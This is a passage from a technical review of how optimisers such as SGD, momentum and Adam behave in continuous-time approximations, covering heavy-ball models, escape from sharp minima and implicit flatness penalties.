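or 9.5η with β1 = 0.9. The coupled equations give 10η. The two descriptions therefore agree closely about the ball and differ mainly in whether such a light one deserves the name. Kovachki and Stuart think that the popular comparison with a damped ball is "misleading" for fixed momentum, although they find the mass useful for describing oscillations early in a run.

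One experiment trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on handwritten digits. It compared momentum of 0.9 with plain SGD at ten times the learning rate, and both methods used the batches in the same order.

| Learning rate for momentum | Final training error, momentum | Final training error, plain SGD at ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 10.68 | 10.65 |
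| 1/4 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| 1/2 | 4.02 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 3.68 | no result |

Inertia made almost no difference to the error at small learning rates, but momentum did better at large ones. Kovachki and Stuart attribute momentum's practical success to greater stability. They also note that the 1986 paper that introduced momentum to neural networks reported finding the same solutions without it by using a smaller learning rate.

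For Adam with fixed memories and no noise, both averages catch up with the current gradient, and the limit is θ′ = −∇L/(|∇L| + ε). Nearly every coordinate moves downhill at speed 1, regardless of the size of its slope. With noise, the velocity is the average of −m/P over the noise at the current θ. This velocity need not point along the average gradient.

Malladi and colleagues chose a third scaling to keep the randomness, which averages out in both of the limits above. A simple example is RMSProp with a constant average gradient ḡ and noise with a much larger standard deviation σ. RMSProp divides the gradient by about σ, so each step has mean −ηḡ/σ and variance η². After k steps, the total displacement has mean −kηḡ/σ and variance kη². As η shrinks, both stay the same only if k grows like 1/η² and σ grows like 1/η. Because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size,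 the learning rate should double when the batch size quadruples, whereas the SGD rule would quadruple it. Malladi and colleagues confirmed this square-root rule in experiments on vision and language models.

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) restates their equation for RMSProp as

dθ = −P⁻¹(∇L dt + σ₀Σ^(1/2) dW)

du = c(diag Σ − u) dt

Here u is v/σ², Σ is the noise covariance divided by σ², σ₀ = ση, c = (1 − β2)/η², and P = σ₀√u + εη. The second line omits the squared average gradient, so v measures only the noise. The equation is therefore unsuitable for full-batch training, and Malladi and colleagues show that no stochastic equation of this kind can exist when the noise is much smaller than the gradient.

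Callisti, Romito and Triggiano (2025), in *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD*, place the last two scalings in one family. They argue heuristically that a limit keeps both the memory and the noise only if 1 − β2 shrinks like η^(1+c) and the batch size like η^(2c), for some c between 0 and 1. Setting c = 0 keeps the batch size constant and gives the coupled equations, while c = 1 gives Malladi and colleagues' scaling. For any c above 0, the batch size would fall below one example as η goes to 0, so the limit makes sense only as an approximation at moderate η.

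One step of Theorem 2 treats the fluctuations of v as extra noise in the ball's motion. At the next order of accuracy, Callisti and colleagues also find an extra random term, and it is independent of the noise that drives θ if the gradient noise has no skew. But this term appears in the equation for v, so it affects the ball's motion only through the preconditioner.

Heredia keeps a second-order term without any new scaling. Expanding one step as θ(t + η) − θ(t) ≈ ηθ′ + ½η²θ″ gives

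(η/2)θ″ + θ′ = −m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

with a single v shared by all coordinates, and the averages computed from the whole history of gradients. Gould and Tanaka have the same term in an equation for AdamW with a separate v for each coordinate. The visible mass η/2 comes from the discrete step and would be there without momentum. Most of the inertia is hidden on the right-hand side. The gradients in m are on average nine steps old when β1 = 0.9, and this delay of 9η plus the half step accounts for Kovachki and Stuart's 9.5η.

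| Held fixed as η shrinks | Time after k steps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| β1 and β2 | kη | a first-order flow, with no mass |
| (1 − β1)/η and (1 − β2)/η | kη | the coupled equations, a ball of mass P/a |
| (1 − β1)/η², (1 − β2)/η² and η times the noise | kη² | a stochastic equation in which v records only noise |

At the default settings, the best simple description probably lies between the first two rows. Since b/a is 0.01, m adjusts a hundred times faster than v. Replacing m by the gradient but keeping the equation for v gives θ′ = −∇L/P, the equation for RMSProp. *Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Zheng and Song, 2026) uses the same small ratio to derive a slow manifold for full-batch Adam, a surface of states that quickly attracts nearby solutions. At this ratio, Adam's memory is mostly in its step sizes rather than its velocity. With β2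 = 0.95, the ratio is 0.5 and the two averages adjust at similar speeds.

Inertia still matters in directions of high curvature. Near a minimum, with P frozen and curvature S in some coordinate, the ball obeys x″ + ax′ + (aS/P)x = 0. It overshoots only if S/P is above a/4, which is 25 at the default settings. Below that value, it approaches the minimum slowly, much as gradient flow would. Adam's updates become unstable only when S/P reaches 38/η, or 38,000, so the ball oscillates stably for values of S/P between 25 and 38,000.

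### How far the ball coasts

The heavy-ball account requires Adam to have enough inertia to cross a sharp minimum. The earlier figure of 9η for the coasting distance assumes that |m|/√v is 1 when the gradient vanishes and that v then stays constant. At the default β2, v decays so slowly that the distance hardly changes, but with β2 = 0.95 it decays fast enough to increase the distance to 12η.

The ratio |m|/√v is often smaller than 1. When noise dominates, successive gradients mostly cancel in m, so the ratio is typically about 0.23 for β1 = 0.9 and the ball coasts a distance of about 2η. The ratio can also exceed 1. Gould and Tanaka derive an upper bound of about 7.5 at the default settings, and a gradient that grows by 11 per cent a step after a long quiet period brings the ratio to nearly 7.3. The ball would then coast about 66η, or 0.066 at the usual learning rate. Kingma and Ba's limit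 of 3.16 is too low for this case because it covers only a single gradient after a run of zeros.

In rare cases, then, Adam could cross a dip several times wider along one parameter than the earlier estimate of 0.01. It could cross a much wider dip along a diagonal. If a million parameters each coast by 0.009 at once, the network moves a Euclidean distance of 9. Noise makes this unlikely, because every one of those gradients must have kept its sign for a while. Still, coasting only a short way in each parameter does not rule out crossing a dip that is wide in Euclidean distance.

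The changing mass counts against the heavy-ball account. The dips in the earlier example had walls so steep that friction had no time to act on them. Adam's v does have time to react. A wall of depth D and width ℓ has slope D/ℓ, and a ball with speed u crosses it in a time of about ℓ/u, so it raises v by roughly

b(D/ℓ)² × ℓ/u = bD²/(ℓu)

For a given depth, a steeper wall increases v more. With b and u equal to 1, a wall 0.001 wide and 0.1 deep raises v from 1 to about 11. By the time the ball reaches the floor, its mass has more than tripled, and it has lost energy through the term P′/(2a) in the energy equation as well as through ordinary friction. Narrow, steep dips are therefore harder to leave than they would be for a ball of constant mass, unless the wall is so thin that Adam steps over it without computing a gradient there.

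### Flat in Adam's coordinates

Suppose that the ball does settle in flat minima. There is still the question of which curvature counts. If P is constant, the coordinates φ = P^(1/2)θ turn the equation of motion into

φ″/a + φ′ + ∇L = 0

with the gradient now taken in φ. All coordinates have the same mass, and the ball is an ordinary one. The change of coordinates alters no value of the loss, but sharpness in φ is the preconditioned sharpness, so if this ball prefers flat minima, it prefers those with low preconditioned sharpness.

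As in the network with two weights, these may not be the flattest minima as measured by the raw Hessian. In Barakat and Bianchi's analysis, how fast Adam settles into a nearby minimum likewise depends on the raw Hessian only through its rescaled version.

A defender of the heavy-ball account can reply that the raw coordinates also depend on an arbitrary choice of units, and that flatness in Adam's coordinates is still a kind of flatness. This seems right but incomplete. If P were about the same in every coordinate and at every minimum, the choice of coordinates would hardly matter, because rescaling by a common factor doesn't change which minima are flatter.

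But P depends on where Adam is. Two minima with different gradient noise have different preconditioners, so no single change of coordinates can be used to compare them. Without noise, v decays to zero and P to ε at any critical point, which makes the preconditioned sharpness 10⁸ times the raw sharpness. With η = 0.001, Adam could then be stable only at a minimum with raw sharpness below 0.00038. The continuous ball can settle at much sharper minima because the instability comes from the finite step.

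### Rest points that are not minima

The other objection is that Adam may not converge to a minimum when its gradients are noisy and its memory is fixed (constant β1 and β2). Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, study this case on a simple problem. The loss for a data point X is |θ − X|², so the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the data. X takes only two distinct values, and the learning rate falls slowly to zero. They prove that Adam converges to the mean if and only if the distribution of X is symmetric, which here means that the two values are equally likely. SGD converges to the mean in every case.

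This happens because m and v come from the same gradients. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its mean is 0.1. At θ = 0.1 the gradient is usually 0.2 and occasionally −1.8, which average to zero. But each −1.8 also raises v, so Adam divides the rare large gradients by a larger number than the common small ones. The pull towards 1 is therefore too weak, and Adam comes to rest below 0.1. With one example per batch and the default β1 and β2, expanding 1/√v to first order puts the rest point at 0.0996. With β2 = 0.95, expanding to second order gives about 0.09.

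In the coupled equations, β2 goes to 1 as η shrinks, so v stops fluctuating and the ball can rest only where ∇L is zero. Judging by these numbers, the real algorithm is close to that limit at the default β2. Dereich and colleagues also prove, for strongly convex problems and as long as Adam stays bounded, that the error shrinks in proportion to 1 − β2 and to one over the batch size.

The reply is less convincing on a loss surface with flat directions. Adam comes to rest where the slope of the loss balances the bias, so its displacement from the minimum is roughly the bias divided by the curvature. A bias that is negligible in a steep bowl can therefore shift the parameters a long way in a shallow one. Along a manifold of minimisers, there is no slope to balance the bias, so even a very small bias could keep Adam moving.

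### Convergence in continuous time

Under the condition on a and b, Barakat and Bianchi prove that the noise-averaged ball approaches the set of critical points. It converges to a single critical point if the loss satisfies a Łojasiewicz inequality, as all analytic functions do. This inequality limits how flat the loss can be near a critical point, relative to its height above or below that point. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau add that if the saddles and maxima are isolated and have a direction of negative curvature, the set of starting points that lead to them has measure zero. The ball therefore almost always ends in a local minimum, but the theorem doesn't show whether that minimum is sharp or flat.

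Two papers from late 2026 go further. Huffman and Cohen (2026), in *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam*, treat a network with infinitely many neurons as a probability distribution over neuron parameters. They place ε inside the square root, and for gradients bounded by K in each coordinate they prove convergence to the set of equilibria when

b ≤ 4a(1 + ε/K²)

With ε as small as it is in practice, this barely extends the old range, but the condition is sharp. For any settings beyond it, there is a smooth loss in three dimensions on which the ball moves in a cycle forever. There may be several equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one the network reaches. Random forcing of m keeps the average squared momentum above zero, so the system no longer settles at these equilibria.

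Wang and Ning (2026), in *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW*, add weight decay, which contributes a term −λθ to the velocity. The ball now rests where

∇L + λPθ = 0

with √v in P at its local average, so the rest points are in general not critical points of the loss. For small λ, Wang and Ning prove convergence to a single point if the critical points are isolated and the Hessian has at most one zero eigenvalue at each. With two zero eigenvalues, persistent motion is possible. Their example is a smooth, strictly convex loss with a unique minimum, around which AdamW can keep moving without ever settling, because the noise level varies from place to place and changes the preconditioner.

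This matters for the flatness question because each zero eigenvalue of the Hessian gives a direction in which the minimum is flat to second order. Large networks probably have many such directions, and no critical point on a manifold of minimisers is isolated, so the theorem on convergence to a point does not apply there. Wang and Ning show, under further assumptions, that AdamW approaches a surface whose dimension equals the number of zero eigenvalues, but it may keep moving along that surface.

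The discrete algorithm can also fail to settle where the continuous one does. Belotto da Silva and Gazeau describe cycles in which Adam oscillates forever, even with exact gradients. Zheng and Song trained a network to solve a Poisson equation using full-batch Adam with the default memories, and tracked how much each part of the loss contributed to the updates. Over 10,000 steps, the contributions first changed smoothly, then spiked intermittently, and finally oscillated persistently. Their slow-manifold analysis covers only the smooth phase.

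## The view that noise drives SGD, more than Adam, out of sharp minima

Without noise, a ball that has lost its energy to friction stays in the minimum it has reached. In the escape account, gradient noise from a series of unusual batches can carry the parameters up the side of a valley and over the lowest pass into the next one. If this happens much sooner in sharp valleys than in flat ones, a long training run will probably end in a flat one. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adaptive Inertia* that noise selects flat minima well for SGD and less well for Adam.

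### How long an escape takes

The theory goes back to a problem that Hendrik Kramers studied in 1940, in which heat shakes a particle out of an energy well. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, applied it to SGD. Let ΔL be the height of the pass above the valley floor. If the noise in the direction of the pass has constant variance Σ, the SGD equation has a steady state in which the probability density at θ is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), with

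T = ηΣ/2

T acts as a temperature. The density at the pass is exp(−ΔL/T) times the density at the floor, so the mean escape time τ grows roughly like exp(ΔL/T).

The derivation assumes that the loss is close to quadratic around the valley floor and around the pass. It also assumes that escape is slow enough for the parameters to settle into their steady state inside the valley long before they leave, which physicists call quasi-equilibrium. Finally, it assumes that the noise is weak, with ΔL several times larger than T, so that nearly all escapes go through the lowest pass.

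The fourth assumption is specific to neural networks. It sets the noise covariance equal to the Hessian divided by the batch size B:

Σ ≈ H/B

Near a minimum the average gradient is almost zero, so the gradient noise covariance Σ is approximately the average outer product of single-example gradients, divided by the batch size B. For a model whose predicted probabilities match the data, that average equals the Hessian. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama compared the two matrices in a small network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits and found a correlation of up to 0.999.

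The temperature is then ηH/(2B), where H now stands for the curvature in the escape direction, and

log τ ≈ 2BΔL/(ηH)

apart from a factor in front of the exponential. (The full formula averages 1/H at the floor with 1/|H| at the pass.) Sharp valleys are hotter, so SGD leaves them exponentially sooner than flat ones with the same barrier. The fourth assumption is responsible for this. If the noise had the same strength everywhere, curvature would affect only the factor in front.

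### The same calculation for Adam

Close to a minimum, noise dominates the gradient, so v ≈ Σ and P ≈ √Σ. Dividing each step by P weakens the pull towards the minimum by a factor P and the variance of the noise by P². The temperature becomes

T = ηΣ/(2P) = η√Σ/2 = (η/2)√(H/B)

| Optimiser | Temperature | Log escape time |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | ηH/(2B) | 2BΔL/(ηH) |
| SGD with momentum | ηH/(2B) | 2BΔL/(ηH) |
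| Adam | (η/2)√(H/B) | 2√B ΔL/(η√H) |

For the same barrier, a valley with 100 times the curvature has a log escape time 100 times smaller for SGD but only 10 times smaller for Adam. If the log escape time is 1,000 for both optimizers in the flatter valley, it is 10 for SGD and 100 for Adam in the sharper one.

In this theory, Adam favours flat minima less strongly than SGD does, but it still escapes sharp valleys much sooner than flat ones. The entry "sharp" for adaptive learning rates under minima selection in Xie and colleagues' summary table is therefore too strong. Suppose the log escape time is 40 for both optimisers and the curvature then rises fourfold. The log escape time falls to 10 for SGD and 20 for Adam, so Adam escapes the sharper valley faster than the flatter one by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million.

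The learning rates also affect which optimiser leaves a valley first. With learning rates of 0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam, and batches of 128, SGD has the higher temperature wherever the curvature exceeds about 0.013. At a curvature of 10, its temperature is 28 times Adam's. In very flat valleys, Adam leaves first.

The square-root scaling also depends on Xie and colleagues' idealisation of v as a full matrix aligned with the Hessian, whereas Adam keeps only one number per parameter. If a sharp direction is spread evenly over a million parameters, raising its curvature barely changes v for any of them, so P stays nearly constant and the log escape time scales as 1/H, as for SGD. If the whole Hessian grows by a common factor, the square-root scaling still holds.

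The same adaptive scaling helps Adam at saddle points. SGD's mean squared displacement there after k steps is about |H|η²k/B, so SGD hardly moves in directions of low curvature, while Adam's displacement is about η²k in every direction. Xie and colleagues think this is why Adam trains quickly, even though it generalises worse than SGD on image classification.

### Why the heavy-ball equation gives a different verdict

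Xie and colleagues also describe Adam as a heavy ball with friction. With η̂ = η/P for the effective learning rate, their equation is

Mθ″ + γMθ′ + ∇L = noise, where M = η̂/(1 − β1) and γ = (1 − β1)/η̂

For constant P, this is the equation of the previous section on a different clock, with noise added.

Heusel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from nearly the same model because they considered the ball earlier, while it is still moving fast across the valley. Xie and colleagues consider it after friction has used up its initial energy, when only noise can lift it out. In the steady state, the density is proportional to exp(−(L + kinetic energy)/T). Potential and kinetic energy enter as separate factors, so the ball's mass does not affect how much of its time it spends high on the valley wall.

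Inertia therefore drops out of the exponent and appears only in the factor in front, which contains

√(1 + 4|H|/(γ²M)) + 1

with H taken at the pass. For SGD without momentum this is 2. With η = 0.1, β1 = 0.9 and |H| = 1, it is 3.24, so momentum makes the escape take about 1.6 times as long instead of helping the ball out.

SGD's noise is strongest where the loss is most curved, which ejects the parameters from sharp basins. Adam's preconditioner P divides by the size of that noise and so evens it out. Both arguments can be right about their own stage of training, and they conflict only as explanations of where Adam ends up.

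### Escape in a single jump

Zhou, Feng and colleagues had reached a similar ranking with a different kind of noise in *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020). They built on *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), in which Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, with a density that falls off like 1/|x|^(1+α) for α below 2. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the parameters occasionally make a very large jump.

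A jump can clear a barrier of any height if it is long enough, so what matters is the width of the basin. Zhou and colleagues accordingly call a minimum flat if its basin has a large volume, which includes valleys that are steep on one side and gentle on the other. For both optimisers, they find an escape time of order

η^(1−α)/m(W)

where W is the set of jumps that lead out of the basin and m(W) is its size. They expect Adam to be slower because its average m smooths out extreme batches, because it uses a smaller learning rate, and because its scaling evens out the noise between directions, which they say shrinks W.

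The argument about W contains an error. In one dimension, with curvature λ and noise scale ζ, a jump y is harmless, meaning it stays inside the basin, if λζ²y² is below some constant h. This means |y| < √h/(ζ√λ), so weaker noise makes more jumps harmless. But the volume Zhou and colleagues give for the harmless set is proportional to λζ² in each direction, so it shrinks as the noise weakens. They conclude that SGD has fewer harmless jumps than Adam because SGD's noise is weak in most directions. With the correct formula, that weak noise would give SGD more harmless jumps than Adam.

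SGD may still escape sharp minima more readily than Adam. One jump in one noisy direction is enough to leave a minimum, and SGD's noise is concentrated in the sharpest directions, so total volume is probably the wrong measure. But then the result depends on how strong the noise is in those few directions, which the proof does not determine.

Researchers also disagree about whether the noise is heavy-tailed at all. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama reproduced Şimşekli and colleagues' experiment and found heavy tails only when they pooled the values of different parameters. When they measured the noise across batches, it looked Gaussian for batch sizes above 16. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports light tails from several diagnostics. The disagreement stems partly from the usual estimator of α, which assumes a distribution with infinite variance, as *Revisiting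 the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) points out. Language models may be different, since *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found heavy tails in all layers of nanoGPT, a small language model. The Gaussian theory is therefore probably safer for image classifiers than for language models.

### The escape-time experiments

Xie and colleagues measured escape times on the ten-dimensional Styblinski–Tang function, a standard test function with clearly separated valleys. A hundred times for each setting, they started the optimiser at the bottom of a valley and counted the steps until it left, using batches of ten random data points for noise. To vary the sharpness, they multiplied every parameter by √k inside the function, which multiplies the Hessian by k and leaves the barrier height unchanged. For momentum, the log escape time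 was nearly linear in 1/k (correlation 0.998). For Adam, it was closer to linear in 1/√k (0.998) than in 1/k (0.986).

This agrees with the theory but is a weaker test than it seems. Multiplying every parameter by √k is a change of units. In the original units, SGD on the rescaled function is equivalent to SGD on the original function with learning rate kη, and Adam is likewise equivalent to Adam with learning rate √k η. The experiment therefore confirms that the log escape time is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the two powers of k follow from the update rules. It does not test whether sharper minima of a neural network have stronger noise.

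Zhou and colleagues used the one-dimensional loss min(x², a(x − 1)²), whose basin at x = 1 narrows as a grows. They ran SGD with simulated heavy-tailed noise a thousand times from the bottom of that basin, for 2,000 steps each. It escaped in every run for a = 100,000, in 65.6 per cent of runs for a = 500 and in 10.1 per cent for a = 150. They saw similar behaviour with Adam, so the experiment supports the claim that narrower basins are easier to escape but does not show which optimiser escapes more readily.

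They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under SGD, accuracy rose slowly at first, dropped suddenly after about 1,000 steps on MNIST and 150 on CIFAR-10, and then improved quickly. They interpret the drop as a jump into another basin, and saw no similar drop under Adam. However, the theory requires a network to settle in a minimum before escaping it, and a network has hardly settled after 150 steps.

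### Adai, an optimiser built on the theory

If adaptive learning rates weaken the selection of flat minima and inertia does not, an optimiser could adapt the inertia instead. Xie and colleagues' Adai uses the same learning rate for every parameter and gives each its own memory:

β1 = 1 − 0.1 v/v̄

where v̄ is the mean of v over all parameters, and β1 is kept between 0 and 0.999. A parameter with average v gets the usual 0.9, one with a tenth of that gets 0.99, and one with ten times as much gets no momentum. The log escape time scales as 1/H, as for SGD.

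The table gives the test errors of five image classifiers, in per cent, averaged over three runs. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with a hundred classes.

| Dataset and network | Adai | SGD with momentum | AdamW | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 4.74 | 5.01 | 5.08 | 6.53 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 6.00 | 6.42 | 6.48 | 7.31 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 20.79 | 21.52 | 22.99 | 27.16 |
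| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 19.59 | 19.81 | 21.55 | 25.11 |
| CIFAR-100, GoogLeNet | 20.55 | 21.21 | 21.29 | 26.12 |

On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, a ResNet50 had an error rate of 23.2 per cent with Adai, 23.5 with SGD and 27.1 with Adam. Adai had no advantage over Adam in language modelling. An LSTM, an older type of language model, reached a test perplexity of 74.3 with both and 74.9 with SGD (lower is better).

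The order of Adai, SGD and Adam on images matches the theory, but most of Adam's deficit in the table is probably not due to slow escape. AdamW, which has the same adaptive scaling as Adam and differs only in how it applies weight decay, closes between two thirds and nearly all of Adam's gap to SGD. When Xie and colleagues reduced the weight decay to a fifth, AdamW beat SGD on four of the five networks, though they consider SGD poorly tuned at that setting. They also tuned the learning rate for SGD and Adai on the CIFAR tasks but left the adaptive methods at their defaults.

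The theory also doesn't explain Adai's lead over SGD, since both have the same exponent. *Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization* (2026) still uses the theory's assumptions to compare Adam with a new optimiser, InvAdam.

### Does training last long enough?

The theory requires barriers high enough for the parameters to settle behind them but low enough to cross during training. Xie and colleagues suggest that ΔL should be at least six times T. With their example values of η = 0.01 and B = 128, if the curvature is 1 at both the floor and the pass and ΔL is exactly six times T, the formula gives a mean escape time of about 250,000 steps. Training for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 takes only about 78,000. With a curvature of 10, the escape takes 25,000 steps, which is short enough to happen during training, but raising ΔL to eight times T increases this to 187,000.

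SGD can therefore cross only a narrow range of the barriers to which the theory applies, at least at this learning rate. Xie and colleagues reply that the formula fitted escapes that took between 50 and 100,000 steps in experiments. This is good evidence for the formula, but weaker evidence that such escapes determine where a large network ends up.

There is little direct evidence of repeated escapes from minima in real training. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014) found no sign that local minima slowed SGD. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) studied SGD with periodic restarts of the learning rate, which might be expected to move the parameters from one minimum to another. The parameters did tend to cross barriers, but the experiments did not support the idea that they converged to several minima and escaped from them.

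### Are there barriers to cross?

In large networks, the valleys may not be separate. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) constructed paths between random pairs of minima in ResNets and DenseNets, and the training loss stayed almost constant along them. If ΔL is close to zero, so is the exponent, and the formula no longer applies.

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama answer that noise proportional to the Hessian vanishes in perfectly flat directions, so SGD hardly diffuses along them and has to leave over the higher barriers. This defends the formula but leaves out other kinds of motion, such as the drift along connected minima that Li and colleagues describe. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) offers a compromise in which flatness is still favoured, but without a barrier to cross. Curvature typically rises along the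 connecting paths as they leave a minimum, and noise then pushes SGD back towards the flatter end, much as a barrier would.

### How noise acts in newer equations

The assumption Σ ≈ H/B also ignores the noise's dependence on the loss L. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (Mori, Ziyin and colleagues, 2021) derives Σ ≈ 2LH/B for squared error, so the noise shrinks as the network fits its data. The escape rate then depends on a power of the ratio of the loss at the saddle to the loss at the minimum. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) likewise finds that escape time grows polynomially with barrier height instead of exponentially. In both analyses SGD still leaves sharp minima sooner, but its preference for flat ones is weaker.

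The comparison with Adam is less certain. In *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, Compagnoni and colleagues object that Xie and colleagues had no formal guarantee that their equation approximates Adam, and that Zhou and colleagues' equation has random coefficients, which are sound only under special conditions. Compagnoni and colleagues derive a new equation under weaker assumptions and find that it follows Adam closely on several small networks, including a ResNet and a transformer.

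For a quadratic loss with constant noise, their steady-state variances are

SGD: ηΣ/(2H)  Adam: η√Σ/(2H)

These correspond to the temperatures ηΣ/2 and η√Σ/2, so the new equation supports this part of Xie and colleagues' calculation. But curvature affects the temperature only through Σ. If two minima differ in curvature but have equally strong noise, neither optimiser has an exponential preference for the flatter one.

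The square root also means that Adam's temperature falls more slowly than SGD's as noise fades. Mori and colleagues' formula then makes SGD's temperature proportional to the loss and Adam's proportional to the square root of the loss. Late in training, when the loss is close to zero, Adam may therefore have a higher temperature than SGD and escape minima faster, unless its learning rate has fallen much further than SGD's.

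Noise also slows down Adam, but not SGD. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise doubles the time Adam needs to settle into quasi-equilibrium near a minimum. In AdamW, weight decay of strength λ keeps the steady-state variance below η/(2λ) however strong the noise is, while the escape formula for Adam has no such limit.

Compagnoni and colleagues find that β1 and β2 do not affect the final loss within a basin, much as inertia does not affect Xie and colleagues' exponent. But on a simple surface with several basins, β1 and β2 influenced which basin AdamW entered. Adam's running averages may therefore matter most before the parameters settle, a stage that escape theory does not cover.

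## The view that Adam's memory can push towards or away from flatness

Before the parameters settle in a valley, Adam's two averages still contain gradients from earlier points, and these old gradients affect its next steps. Matias Cattaneo and Boris Shigida have studied this effect in a series of papers, one of them with Jason Klusowski. Their method, memory removal, replaces the optimiser with one that uses only the current parameters, plus a correction of order η² at each step for the missing history. If the correction is the gradient of some function, that function acts like a penalty added to the loss.

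### Momentum as a penalty on steep slopes

Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, introduce the method with full-batch gradient descent with momentum. If the optimiser has been moving downhill at a steady pace, then k steps ago the parameters were at about θ + kηg, where the gradient was about g + kηHg. Momentum gives that gradient the weight (1 − β1)β1ᵏ. The average age of the gradients in m is therefore β1/(1 − β1) steps, and

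m ≈ g + η β1/(1 − β1) Hg

Since Hg is half the gradient of |g|², a step along m is approximately a step of plain gradient descent on the modified loss

L + η β1/(2(1 − β1)) |g|²

For β1 = 0.9 the penalty is 4.5η|g|². On the quadratic ½θ² with η = 0.01, plain gradient descent multiplies θ by 0.99 at each step. Momentum eventually multiplies it by 0.98887, and gradient descent on the modified loss multiplies it by 0.98910. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the difference between momentum and plain gradient descent.

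The heavy-ball equation contains nearly the same penalty. A ball with unit friction and a small mass M has an acceleration of about H∇L, so its velocity is about −∇L − MH∇L, which is gradient flow on L + ½M|∇L|². With Kovachki and Stuart's mass of 9.5η, the penalty is 4.75η|∇L|², and the extra 0.25η comes from the discrete step. Inertia can therefore push the ball towards flat regions without carrying it over any barrier.

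In a one-dimensional valley with loss ½Sx², the squared gradient is S²x², or 2S times the loss. At equal loss, the flatter valley therefore has the gentler slope. In the network with two weights, |g|² is 2L(a² + b²), so the penalty steers the path towards the flatter part of the curve ab = 1. The gradient and the penalty are both zero everywhere on that curve, so the penalty can influence where the optimiser reaches the curve but cannot move it along the curve afterwards.

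With random batches, a second penalty appears, which need not vanish at a minimum. Averaged over all orders in which the batches could come, it is

η β1/(2(1 + β1)) tr Σ

where tr Σ, the trace of the noise covariance, is the total variance of the batch gradient. For β1 = 0.9 this is about 0.24η tr Σ. If Σ ≈ H/B, as escape theory assumes, it penalises the sum of the curvatures.

Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, prove that full-batch momentum, after a short transient and for small enough η, is exactly plain gradient descent on some modified loss. The squared-gradient penalty is the first term of a series for it. On a quadratic with curvature S, the series converges if

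ηS < (1 − √β1)/(1 + √β1)

which is 0.026 for β1 = 0.9, about where the ball begins to overshoot. The modified loss therefore does not cover the most curved directions of a network trained at the edge of stability.

### Adam's two memories have opposite effects

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, analysed Adam itself. With full batches and a slowly changing gradient, every coordinate moves by about η per step, whatever the size of its slope. The gradient k steps ago was then about g + kη∇‖g‖₁, where the 1-norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Write A1 = β1/(1 − β1) and A2 = β2/(1 − β2) for the average ages of the gradients in m and v. In coordinate j,

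mⱼ ≈ gⱼ + ηA1 ∂ⱼ‖g‖₁

√vⱼ ≈ |gⱼ| + ηA2 sign(gⱼ) ∂ⱼ‖g‖₁

Dividing the first line by the second and keeping terms of first order in η gives

mⱼ/√vⱼ ≈ (gⱼ + η(A1 − A2) ∂ⱼ‖g‖₁)/|gⱼ|

Adam therefore moves roughly as if its loss were L + η(A1 − A2)‖g‖₁. The 1-norm is a proxy for a kind of sharpness, because the loss can rise by about r‖g‖₁ if every parameter may move by up to r. The added term pushes Adam towards flatness by this measure when A1 > A2, and away from it when A1 < A2.

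| β1 | β2 | A1, from m | A2, from v | Coefficient A1 − A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 9 | 999 | −990 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 9 | 19 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 99 | 999 | −900 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Momentum pushes Adam towards flatness, as it does SGD, but at the usual settings the memory of squared gradients pushes it away more strongly. The two effects have opposite signs because m is in the numerator of Adam's step and v is in the denominator. Suppose that the gradient of one coordinate has been shrinking. Because the Hessian is symmetric, moving this coordinate further downhill also reduces ‖g‖₁. The older, larger gradients in m lengthen the coordinate's step, which helps to reduce the norm, while those in v shorten the step.

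Cattaneo and colleagues suggest this may partly explain reports that adaptive methods find sharper minima than SGD and generalise worse. They tested the idea on a two-parameter loss much like ½(ab − 1)². As predicted, raising β1 moved Adam's path towards smaller ‖g‖₁ and raising β2 moved it away.

Setting β1 above β2 would make the coefficient positive, but Adam tends to diverge when β1 is much larger than β2. Setting them equal is safer and removes the bias against flatness, though it doesn't create a bias towards it. Lion, an optimiser that steps along the sign of an averaged gradient and keeps no average of squared gradients, also has no bias either way. Cattaneo and Shigida find that Lion's correction is close to zero and suggest that this partly explains why it generalises better than AdamW on several tasks.

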